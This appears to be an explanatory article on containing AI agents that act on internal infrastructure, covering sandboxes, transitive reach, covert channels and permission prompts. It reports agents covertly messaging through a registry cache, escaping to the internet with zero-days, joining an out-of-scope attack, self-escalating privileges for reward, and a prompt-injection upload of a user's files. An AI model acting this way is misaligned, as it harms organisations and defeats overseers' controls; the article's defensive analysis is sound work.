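# Containing autonomous AI agents that act on an organisation's internal infrastructure

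## Agents, internal systems and what containment has to do

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents on computers with no direct connection to the internet. It gave them access to one internal server, a package registry, so that they could install software. In May, some of these agents began leaving messages for one another on the registry, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through it, neither of which OpenAI had intended. OpenAI described these events that August in its technical report on what followed.

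A package registry is a server that stores software packages and supplies them to other machines, often keeping copies of packages from the internet. The agents' computers were sandboxes, restricted environments meant to keep the code inside them away from other systems. Containment means restricting what such agents can access, watching what they do, stopping them when they go too far and restoring what they changed. Most of its methods come from ordinary computer security. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to a US government inquiry that the old security principles still apply to agents, and equally wide agreement that they need adapting.

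### What an agent is

An agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that chooses and carries out a series of actions to complete a task. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as having at least one generative model and scaffolding, which is ordinary software that gives the model its tools. The model writes a command, and the scaffolding runs it and adds the output to the text the model uses to write its next command. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to finish, and a single model can power thousands of runs at once.

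NIST confined its questions to agents that can change external state, meaning they can make lasting changes outside the agent system. That limit makes sense for containment too, because an agent's bad command takes effect as soon as the scaffolding runs it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does nothing until a person acts on it. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on an agent program that handles files, runs tools and installs extensions, argues that such agents are insecure by default because one loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, extensibility and privileged access to the machine. Plenty of ordinary software has one or two of these, such as a web browser, which reads untrusted pages but doesn't normally have access to the build system.

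### One job, from edit to release

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix how its billing software reads dates. The job has four steps, and each needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system who is asking and what they may do. Companies arrange this differently, but the following pattern is common.

The agent first edits the code. It copies the repository, changes a few lines and uploads the result to a separate branch, using a repository token. If that token can also write to the main branch, or if a reviewer approves a bad change without reading it, every developer who then updates their copy gets the error too. *Supply chain threats*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains, calls the property at risk source integrity, meaning that the code represents what its producer intended, has been through all the expected checks and has not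 been tampered with afterwards. In July, OpenAI's agents got as far as this step at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Using a key they had recovered from the company, they modified a private repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change and started the automated build. The change was not merged or released.

The fix also needs a newer version of a date-handling package, so the agent requests it by name from the registry, using a token that allows only downloads. If the registry has no copy, it fetches one from the internet and keeps it for later requests. A download-only token can therefore still change what the registry stores. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that agents could post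 messages by creating directories in the registry's cache, with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

Leaving a message in a cache is fairly harmless, but leaving a wrong package there is dangerous because every machine that later requests the package by name will install the wrong contents as if they were genuine. OpenAI's report describes a near miss of this kind, in which one workload got the registry to store an agent-made container image (a program bundled with everything it needs to run) under the name of a trusted image. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload pulled it. Packages also depend on other packages, and SLSA's list of threats notes that each dependency brings the same threats.

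Uploading the change starts the build pipeline, the automated system that turns source code into tested, released software. The agent's token only needs permission to start a build, but the pipeline then runs the agent's code and tests under the pipeline's own credentials. These are often much stronger and may give access to the secrets store, the server that holds the organisation's passwords and keys. A bad change to the pipeline itself affects everything it builds. In the SolarWinds attack, which the security company GitGuardian uses as its example, intruders compromised the build platform and planted code that added malicious behaviour to each build. Reviewing the source would not protect a company against such an attack, because the malicious behaviour is added during the build.

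In the last stage, release, the pipeline signs the finished software with the company's signing key and uploads it with a publishing token. Customers' machines accept the software because the signature is valid. From this point, a wrong write affects people who never agreed to work with an agent. The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026) reports a claim by a group of researchers that AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, the public registry for the Ruby programming language, in May 2026. The researchers said they believed the agents were OpenAI's.

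A careful company would give every program only the permissions its task needs, a rule called least privilege. The agent would be able to write to one branch, download from the registry and start a build, and nothing else. Each of these permissions is reasonable, but together they still put the agent a few steps from access to the signing key.

### Transitive reach

Those few steps are easier to see in a directed graph. Draw a node for each system, and an arrow from $u$ to $v$ wherever someone in control of $u$ could affect $v$, either by sending it requests that it will act on or by supplying something that it will run. The transitive reach of a sandbox $s$ is then every node that some chain of arrows connects it to:

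$$R(s) = \{\, v : \text{a directed path leads from } s \text{ to } v \,\}$$

Take five nodes and four arrows.

| Arrow | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| sandbox → registry | The agent installs packages |
| registry → internet | The registry fetches packages it has no copy of |
| registry → build pipeline | The pipeline installs and runs what the registry supplies |
| build pipeline → secrets store | The pipeline collects the keys for signing and release |

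The sandbox's outbound access, the list of network destinations it may contact, contains only the registry. The internet and the build pipeline are two steps from the sandbox, and the secrets store is three, so $R(\text{sandbox})$ contains all four of the other nodes. The sandbox has no arrow directly to the internet, but it can reach the internet through the registry.

The third arrow is easy to miss because the network traffic runs the other way. The pipeline opens the connection to the registry, and a firewall rule would record it in that direction. Someone who maps only which system contacts which will see that the sandbox reaches the internet but will miss the pipeline and the secrets store.

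The graph also helps in choosing a repair. Deleting the first arrow leaves the sandbox unable to reach anything, but then the agent can't install packages. GitLab, which sells software development tools, analysed the OpenAI case in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) and recommends limiting the registry's outbound connections to the public registries it serves. That reduces the internet node to a handful of sites but leaves the pipeline within reach. Giving the sandboxes a separate registry that no pipeline installs from puts both the pipeline and the secrets store out of reach. With both changes, the agent can still do the billing job, but the company has to maintain two registries.

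A path in the graph does not guarantee that an agent can follow it. A registry fetches packages by design, but it will fetch any address an agent names only if it has a flaw or is badly configured. GitLab therefore warns only that an allowlist passes on the reach of any destination the workload can take over. $R(s)$ is in that sense a worst case. How seriously to take it depends on how good the agents are at finding flaws, and the OpenAI evidence is worrying. GitLab notes that the agents used zero-days, meaning that no advisory existed for them to look up, and that the registry software is closed-source. For agents of that ability, it seems prudent to treat every arrow as passable. The graph can also understate an agent's reach, since it contains only the connections that somebody remembered to draw.

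Research on agent security has reached similar definitions. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes graph-based methods that define the "blast radius" of an action as all the resources a subject can access in a graph of permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents that hand work to sub-agents. Each resource gets a damage score between 0 and 1, and each chain of agents has a damage budget. A sub-agent may touch a resource only if it lies within the scope handed down and its score fits within what remains of the budget. Scope can only narrow at each handover and spending can only grow, so the maximal blast radius of the agent at position $i$ in the chain never exceeds that of the agent before it:

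$$BR_{\max}(p_i) \subseteq BR_{\max}(p_{i-1})$$

If an attacker compromises a sub-agent, the scope and budget at its position limit the damage. This result follows from the definitions and is useful, but it covers only permissions that somebody granted. OpenAI's agents used a flaw in the registry to turn an ordinary credential into an administrator's, and no budget attached to the ordinary credential would have accounted for that.

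### Isolate, monitor, recover

Containment has three tasks. Isolation limits in advance what a run can reach and do, monitoring detects a run that is exceeding its limits and gets it stopped, and recovery returns the affected systems to a state that people can trust. OpenAI's report divides the work in nearly the same way, into prevention, detection and mitigation, and NIST's notice includes questions about constraining the places where agents act, monitoring them, and undoing unwanted actions. Each task can usefully be judged by what it has to achieve when the other two have failed.

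For isolation, that means an unmonitored run whose effects nobody can reverse. The organisation must then be able to tolerate losing everything in $R(s)$. The signing key in the example above fails this test, however strong the sandbox is.

An organisation that relies on monitoring without isolation has to notice a breach, decide what to do and halt the run before the agent does something irreversible. In GitLab's account, the takeover of the registry happened within roughly the first half hour of the test, so a weekly log review would be too late. The monitor also has to use records that the agent cannot alter, which rules out logs on any machine in $R(s)$.

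When isolating and stopping the agent have both failed, responders begin recovery without knowing exactly what it did or when it started. They therefore can't repair only the damage they can see, and have to rebuild from copies the agent couldn't reach and replace every credential it could have accessed, even without evidence of theft. Responders can't take back data the agent has copied out, and a bad release may already be running on customers' machines. Only isolation or a very quick stop can prevent these harms.

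All this assumes that the three can fail separately. If the same credential opens the registry and its backups, stealing it defeats both isolation and recovery. OpenAI's report therefore calls for independent controls, and warns that agents may attack the controls themselves.

### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage by mistake. It might delete a live table when asked to clear out old test data, or install a package with a name similar to that of the one it needs. People make the same mistakes with the same tools, and the usual remedies (narrow permissions, review and backups) work about as well for agents, provided they account for how fast agents act.

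The harm can also come from an outsider. CAISI's *Technical Blog*, by the staff of NIST's AI centre, defines agent hijacking as an attack in which someone puts malicious instructions into data that an agent may read, causing it to take harmful actions. The data could be a web page or a bug report. The attack can work because, in the loop described earlier, the model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and may follow a command that arrives in the data. Defenders can at least look for the hostile text, or keep untrusted text away from agents with powerful credentials.

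An agent can also break a limit without any outsider or misunderstanding, because the limit stops it from completing its task. NIST's notice lists this as a risk from uncompromised models, and NIST writes elsewhere of models that may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". OpenAI gives a small example from training. An agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site and set its update time to a certain value, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, used these to give itself the same rights, and changed the time. Cases like this earned a positive reward, which makes the behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI treats them as related to reward hacking, which is earning a task's reward in a way its designers did not intend.

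It is not always easy to tell whether an agent knowingly crossed a limit or made an honest error, since it might not register that the limit exists. Honest error mostly doesn't explain the main OpenAI incident. Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning text that the agents wrote before acting, and found that some agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. The main motive appears to have been to learn how their test's automated scorer worked.

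This third source is the main concern here because it changes what a control has to withstand. A permission check that blocks a mistaken command usually ends the problem. An agent pursuing its task may instead treat the refusal as information, try another route and pass on what it learned. Such an agent is adaptive, meaning that its next actions depend on what the controls have blocked or revealed, whether within a run, across runs or through training. A hijacked agent can adapt too, but defenders can try to keep the hijacker's text out. In this third case, an obstacle in ordinary work may be enough to trigger the behaviour, and isolation creates obstacles. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. An organisation that tightens a sandbox therefore also has to check that agents can still do their tasks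 inside it.

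## Confining programs before AI agents, 1972 to 2022

Most of the ideas behind agent sandboxes date from the 1970s. By the mid-1960s, manufacturers had begun to sell computers that several people could use at once. Earlier machines served one user at a time, so operators could isolate each job and protect it according to how secret its data was. On a shared machine, different people's programs were in memory together, and only the operating system kept them apart.

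### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted to process secret and unclassified data on the same machines and commissioned a study of how to do it safely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) concluded that defences against outsiders were largely adequate. The main obstacle was the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who could write programs to look for flaws. Operating systems of the time had around 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code had unrestricted access to memory, so one mistake could give such a user control of the whole machine. Attackers had already broken into systems that were claimed to be secure because every known bug had been repaired.

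Anderson's solution was the reference monitor. Whenever a running program tries to read, change or use something, the monitor checks the request against what that program's user is allowed to do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, must check every request, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test for correctness.

These requirements apply to agents almost unchanged. If an agent can edit its own permissions file, the first requirement is not met, and if there is a forgotten second route to the internet, not every request is checked. The size requirement is probably the hardest to meet. An organisation that puts a package registry between its sandboxes and the internet is in effect using the registry as a reference monitor. Registries are large products that do much more than check permissions, so nobody can realistically show that one is free of flaws.

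### The confinement problem

A reference monitor decides whether a program may read some data, but a program with permission to read the data may still pass it on. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service that somebody else wrote, and who wants to be sure that the service can't send the data to the service's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem. A solution must prevent every confined program from leaking data, even if it stops some programs from working.

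Some of the leaks Lampson listed are obvious, such as the service writing the data to a file that its owner can read later. Less obviously, the service could encode data in the bill it sends, since its owner gets a copy. It could open and close a file so that another program finds it locked or free, which conveys one bit at a time. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, which another program could detect as a change in speed. That signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the data through however small the effect, provided it isn't zero.

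The simplest rule that prevents all this is total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even opening a file is a call to the operating system. His weaker rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trusted or also confined. The rule addresses an early form of the problem of transitive reach. A registry with internet access is not confined, so under Lampson's rule a sandbox may call it only if the organisation has good reason to trust it.

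He proposed that the customer should determine everything the service writes on its bills and the load it puts on the machine. Enforcing this could mean slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. If the overhead is too high, a customer willing to accept some leakage can limit the rate of leakage instead.

### How much a shared resource can carry

Two programs can communicate through any resource that one can change and the other can observe, even if it isn't meant for messages, as long as both interpret the changes the same way. Withholding write permission doesn't always prevent this, because a permitted action may change the resource as a side effect. OpenAI's agents left messages on the registry in this way.

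The capacity of such a channel is easy to calculate when there is no noise. Suppose the sender can put the resource into any of $N$ distinguishable states, the receiver always reads the state correctly, and each exchange takes $T$ seconds. Each exchange then carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, and the capacity in bits per second is

$$C = \frac{\log_2 N}{T}$$

A file that is either locked or free has two states, so it carries one bit per exchange. A name of 100 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet has $64^{100} = 2^{600}$ possible values, so it carries 600 bits, enough for two 256-bit encryption keys.

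The US Defense Department set limits for such channels in its criteria for evaluating secure computer systems, adopted as a standard in December 1985. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. It accepts channels below 1 bit per second in most settings, and recommends that systems be able to audit any channel that may exceed 1 bit in 10 seconds. The table converts these rates into 600-bit names.

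| Rate | Meaning in the criteria | One 600-bit name every |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | High above this rate | 6 seconds |
| 1 bit per second | Acceptable below this rate in most settings | 10 minutes |
| 0.1 bits per second | Auditing recommended above this rate | 100 minutes |

A program that creates one such name per second therefore uses a channel six times faster than the rate the Defense Department considered high. Slow channels aren't necessarily safe either, because even at 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in a little over four minutes. Limiting the rate protects large collections of documents much better than it protects a password.

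The thresholds mainly address secrets getting out, but covert channels can also carry harmful instructions in. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) gives the example of an accounts-payable program that contains hidden malicious code. A user with no authority over payments signals to that code through a covert channel, and the program prints cheques for him. For agents that share what they have learned about a control, incoming signals matter at least as much as theft.

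Gligor also shows how a design change can remove a channel. If programs draw memory from a shared pool as needed, one program can signal to another by taking and returning memory. Giving each program a fixed allotment, or each security level its own pool, prevents this. The equivalent for a registry would be a separate cache for each run, which means storing the same packages many times.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

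By 1975, no one had yet found a method for building a large system without security flaws. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* instead offered eight design principles drawn from experience. The last column of the table applies each principle to the billing-software job from the previous section.

| Principle | Rule | Example in the billing job |
|---|---|---|
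| Economy of mechanism | Keep the design small enough to inspect line by line | A short program that forwards approved requests replaces a full registry |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse access unless a rule permits it | The sandbox starts with no network access |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | The registry checks the token even for packages it already holds |
| Open design | Do not rely on attackers' ignorance of the design | The sandbox still holds if the agent has read its configuration |
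| Separation of privilege | Require two keys where feasible | A release needs the pipeline's key and a person's approval |
| Least privilege | Give each program only the permissions its job needs | The repository token can write to one branch |
| Least common mechanism | Minimise what users share and all depend on | The sandboxes have their own registry |
| Psychological acceptability | Make correct use easy | A narrow token is as quick to get as a broad one |

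Least privilege has had the most influence on how organisations set up agents. It limits the damage from an accident and shortens an investigation, since fewer programs could have misused any given permission. But it is difficult to work out everything a user's permissions allow. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer, one must check whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on.

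They doubted two further ideas from physical security. The first was to compare the effort needed to break a control with the attacker's resources. This works for password guessing, but attackers usually defeat computer controls by finding a mistake in them, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Agents that search cheaply and in large numbers make old estimates even less useful. The second was to rely on detecting a break-in afterwards. A forced filing cabinet shows damage, but a clever intruder can undo the damage to a computer's records.

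Even narrow permissions can cause harm when a program acts for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

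The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written, but became unsafe when someone later gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one a given request relied on. He favoured capabilities, unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct output to it.

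A registry that fetches from the internet for a sandbox with no internet access is a similar deputy, and so is a build pipeline that runs an agent's code under the pipeline's own credentials. A hijacked agent is a harder case. Capabilities help a program that keeps track of whom each request is for, but a language model can't be relied on to do that, so it may use a valid capability for the wrong person.

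### Why clean source code is not enough

All these controls depend on software that somebody wrote. Anderson had already warned that even an application written by trustworthy people may run on software that contains a "trap door", a hidden way in. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), showed how such a trap door could survive without appearing in any source code.

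Thompson changed a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, the resulting program would also accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that inserted both changes whenever the compiler compiled itself. He could then compile this version once, install it and delete both changes from the source. The installed compiler would still insert them into every new compiler it built from the clean source.

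The lecture illustrates the mechanism with a harmless example. To add a new symbol for a vertical tab, a programmer first writes into the compiler's source that the symbol means character number 11. Once that version has been compiled, the programmer can remove the number from the source, because each compiler supplies it when building the next.

Clean source code therefore doesn't prove that a program is clean. If an intruder or an agent has controlled a company's build system, the company can't prove its software is clean by rebuilding everything from reviewed source on the same machine, or on a new machine whose tools came from the old one. A provenance record, which states where software came from and how it was built, doesn't help if the compromised system wrote it. The company needs build tools from before the compromise or from an independent origin.

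The company can also use a second, independent compiler to test the suspect one. It builds the suspect compiler from source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If builds are repeatable, the final copy should match the suspect compiler's own build of itself, bit for bit. A difference points to tampering or to a build that isn't repeatable. Thompson noted that the same kind of tampering works in lower layers, down to processor microcode, where it is even harder to detect. Below some level, an organisation has to trust what it has without checking it.

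### Early proposals for confining AI

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) applied these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level general ability. Earlier proposals included limiting the system to answering a few multiple-choice questions, so that it could not talk its operators into releasing it. This was a reasonable worry, because in role-played experiments Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had taken the part of the AI and persuaded human gatekeepers to let them out. Babcock and colleagues accepted that such restrictions were effective, but thought they made a system much less useful and that competitive projects wouldn't adopt them. They wanted a container that developers would use for testing.

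In their main example, which involves no hostility, an AGI learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already used bugs in such games to run their own code, which allows a score of $2^{31}-1$, the largest the game can store. If the program that passes the score to the AGI can hold a bigger number, the AGI can score even higher by breaking out of the game console's software and into the host computer. OpenAI later saw similar behaviour in training, when an agent gave itself administrator rights to set the time on a post.

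The container they asked for had to do six things:

- prevent unintended inputs and outputs, including any information that persists from one test to the next;
- keep logs and debugging records out of the system's control;
- run automatic checks that shut the system down, and that it can neither remove nor inspect in detail;
- make each run repeatable, so that developers can reproduce and study odd behaviour;
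- restore the hardware to its original state after each test;
- stop separate tests from communicating with one another.

A shared registry cache in which agents can leave lasting notes breaks the rules on persistent information and on separate tests.

Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met every requirement on the list. Researchers were still finding holes in operating-system sandboxes and in virtual machines, which simulate a complete computer inside another one. Disconnecting a computer from all networks was not a complete safeguard either, since developers might add connections to get around technical problems. The paper therefore recommends several layers of protection, preferably with alarms in the outer ones, so that developers can shut down a system that has broken through one layer before it gets through the next. Babcock and colleagues expected the research of 2016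 to need only cheap measures.

Other writers doubted that containment could work at all. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm people. The reasoning resembles that of the halting problem, which showed that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever finish. If a harmful action is added to the end of a harmless program, the combined program does harm only if the original program finishes, so a perfect test for harm would also solve the halting problem.

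The proof is sound but has limited bearing on sandboxes, because a sandbox can block network access for all programs, harmless or harmful, without predicting what they will do. Lampson had accepted this drawback in 1973, when he acknowledged that some programs would not work under confinement.

Most older security work assumed that the confined program was fixed or that a human attacker was steering it. Lampson's service may be hostile, but its owner wrote the leak in advance. Thompson's compiler makes the same two insertions every time. Anderson's malicious user is a person who adapts, trying one flaw after another.

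Babcock and colleagues instead expected the program itself to look for weaknesses. They thought that many systems that detected a test would try to pass it, and would try to take control of the test environment if that helped. They therefore wanted shutdown checks that the system could not study. This risk also meant that testing whether a system was dangerous could itself be dangerous. Between tests, they proposed restoring the hardware and erasing anything the system had stored. However, if developers also train the model on its earlier runs, what it learned about the container can remain in the model after the reset.

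## Sandboxes and permissions for coding agents, 2023 to early 2026

Babcock and colleagues wanted a container for testing future AI systems, but from 2023 companies needed containers for everyday programming work because they were connecting language models to command lines, code repositories and outside services. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one design that ran each OpenAI plugin (an add-on that connected ChatGPT to another service) in a separate sandbox, so that a compromised plugin could not bring down the rest. By April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks was recommending a sandbox by default in *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026).

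Agents were also getting more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service. By the time of writing, such access was routine.

### Five grades of enforcement

People used the word "sandboxed" for anything from a read-only folder to a separate virtual machine. In March 2026, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, by the developer georgebuilds, proposed a common scale for comparing products. It splits a sandbox into seven layers: computing, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over particular actions, and logging. Each layer is graded from 0 to 4 by how hard its limits are to get around.

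The network layer has an example of every grade. The kernel mentioned in the table is the core of the operating system and handles all access to files, memory and the network. A proxy is a server that forwards requests for other programs and can refuse some of them.

| Grade | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing enforces a limit | The agent can contact any address |
| 1, cooperative | The confined program can ignore or undo the limit | The settings name a proxy, but a program can connect directly |
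| 2, software-enforced | A separate program enforces the limit, and operators can change it | The system redirects all traffic through a filtering proxy |
| 3, kernel-enforced | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | The kernel drops traffic to unlisted addresses |
| 4, structural | The thing to protect does not exist inside the sandbox | The sandbox has no network device |

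georgebuilds scored 26 products and marked the first version as awaiting community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, points out that nearly all the scores rest on documentation and not on hands-on tests. The grades are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of control than for choosing between two products. The next table applies them to the controls that organisations used most, following the project's scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*. The guide has no entry for written instructions, but it puts "advisory restrictions" at 1.

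| Control | What enforces it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Kernel rules attached to the agent's process | 3 |
| Container | Kernel features that give each group of processes its own view of the machine | 2 |
| Small virtual machine | The processor's virtualisation features and a separate kernel | 4 |
| File limits | The kernel or virtual machine, by exposing only chosen folders | 3 or 4 |
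| Outbound allowlist | A proxy or the kernel | 1 to 3 |
| Internal package mirror | A network rule and the mirror's own settings | No separate grade |
| Short-lived credentials | The service that issues and checks them | 4 |
| Approval prompt | A person | Unscored |
| Written instruction | Nothing outside the model | 1 at most |

### Separating the agent from the machine

Process restrictions are the lightest option. A program must go through the kernel to open a file or a network connection, and the kernel can apply special rules to one program and everything that program starts. Macs do this with a mechanism called Seatbelt. Linux has several mechanisms, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex combines them. According to Harness Architecture, a guide that quotes the Codex source code, one tool restricts file access, a second blocks the network and a third is a backup.

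Such rules take effect almost instantly and work on a developer's own laptop. Under them, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read files but write only inside the project folder, and by default it cannot make network connections. This prevents a stray command from wiping the rest of the disk but leaves private files readable. Pillar Security, a vendor that compared several agents, found that the rival product Cursor could also read the full system by default.

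A sandbox may also allow its restrictions to be turned off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce them for each command, and Anthropic acknowledges that a hostile prompt or a careless approval can cause a command to run without them. Under the scoring guide, a product that allows this can get no higher than grade 1, but georgebuilds gives Claude Code's computing layer a 3. Scorers are also supposed to rate a product's strongest mode, which may explain the difference. The 3 may therefore not apply to a company that allows exceptions.

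A container goes further by giving a group of processes its own view of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes the two Linux features involved. Namespaces give the group separate lists of processes, users, network connections and files, and control groups cap the resources those processes can use. Together they contain most accidents, including a runaway program that fills the memory. But every container on a machine uses the same kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. In *AI agent sandboxing in 2026*, manveerc considers plain containers sufficient for trusted in-house code but not for anything a language model generates.

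Some companies put a substitute kernel between the container and the real kernel. Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that intercepts a container's requests and handles them itself, which exposes far less of the real kernel and raises the grade to 3. Anthropic uses it for code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat service, and discards the files when the session ends. gVisor doesn't imitate the Linux kernel perfectly, so some Linux software doesn't work under it.

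A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent trying to escape would have to get past that kernel's limits and then the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine. Small versions such as Firecracker leave out most of the simulated hardware, so there is less to attack. Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, because its users can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe.

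When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether, so Anthropic moved the loop that calls the model outside it and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that the stronger isolation prevented their software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs, but admits that reading logs afterwards is not live monitoring.

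A strong virtual machine also doesn't stop an agent from misusing the connections and keys that an organisation deliberately puts inside it. georgebuilds says the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, and that this gives a false sense of security. The post cites no survey to show that this setup is the most common, but gives E2B, a cloud service for running agents' code, as an example. E2B scores 4 for computing but 1 for credentials, because the agent can read its secrets as ordinary settings.

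### Limiting files, connections, packages and keys

File limits expose only some folders to the agent. A sandbox that exposes only the project folder scores 3 in the guide, and one that gets a fresh file system every session scores 4. Cowork users can share a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The software must find where each shortcut leads before it checks the path, because a shortcut inside a permitted folder may point outside it.

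Everything in a writable folder remains at risk. The scoring guide warns that an agent could leave a script in a project folder, and that the script could run on the developer's machine even after the sandbox is deleted.

An outbound allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may contact. Its strength depends on how it intercepts traffic, as the first table showed, but even a strong filter may allow too much. An outside researcher showed Anthropic how this could happen in Cowork, whose allowlist had to include Anthropic's own servers. In the demonstration, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's servers were on the list.

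The taxonomy probably would not have revealed this weakness. It counts data theft as "addressed" when the file, network and credential layers all reach grade 2, as Cowork's appear to. The grades measure how hard a control is to bypass, and no control was bypassed here. The taxonomy's second score, granularity, is more informative because it distinguishes filters that check only destinations from those that inspect each request. Anthropic fixed the weakness by switching from the first kind to the second, with a new proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It now recommends treating each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

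Anthropic also noticed that the hypervisor and gVisor had held up, while the proxy it had written itself had failed. This fits Anderson's requirement that mechanisms be small enough to test thoroughly, although years of attacks on widely used software may be just as good a test.

An internal package mirror is a package registry that an organisation runs so its machines don't need to contact public ones. A network rule lets the sandbox contact only the mirror, and the mirror's settings determine which packages it supplies. A mirror that holds a fixed set of reviewed packages keeps out anything newly published. One that fetches whatever a client requests does much less screening, and it also gives the sandbox an indirect route to the internet through the mirror's own connection.

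Even a strict mirror can't protect against a bad package it has already accepted, because packages may run scripts during installation. The scoring guide therefore lists three defences against harmful packages: control of download sources, file limits and logging. The guide doesn't grade mirrors, but a mirror fits its description of grade 2 because it is a separate program that operators can reconfigure.

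The safest arrangement is to keep credentials out of the sandbox. A proxy outside it can add the key to approved requests, so the agent never sees the key. Alternatively, the agent can use a token that works only for one session and a few purposes. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's password store and gives the virtual machine a session token that Anthropic can cancel separately.

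The scoring guide gives both arrangements a 4. This seems generous for session tokens, because the token exists inside the sandbox until it expires. A short life limits how long a thief can use the token, but an agent can still misuse it during the session, and a destructive command may take less than a second.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code launched without a sandbox. It could read files freely but had to ask the user before each write, command or network connection. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests, and says that they paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who has just approved many harmless requests is less likely to notice a dangerous one.

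The sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that couldn't reach beyond the project. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as beginners but also interrupted the agent more, which suggests that they were watching the overall direction of the work. Watching the work this way becomes harder when one person runs several agents.

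A permission prompt also has to appear before the action it covers. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code processed settings from a newly opened project before asking whether the user trusted it. Anthropic fixed the flaws by delaying the processing until the user had answered.

Anthropic later offered a mode in which a second model approves or blocks commands. It catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If each overeager action had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of $n$ would succeed is

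$$P(n) = 1 - 0.83^{\,n}$$

For four actions this is about 53%. Real attempts aren't independent, however. An agent that repeats the same action may fail every time, while one that varies its approach after each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Anthropic accordingly describes the mode as an addition to a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

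Many users simply told the agent what not to do. A rule such as "do not change the live database" is only text in the model's input. It makes a forbidden command less likely, but if the model writes one anyway, the scaffolding runs it unless another component checks it first, as Anderson's reference monitor would. In a long session, the software may also lose the rule when it compresses earlier text to make room.

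Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that her OpenClaw agent deleted her entire inbox, although she had told it to confirm with her before doing anything (NDTV, *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*).

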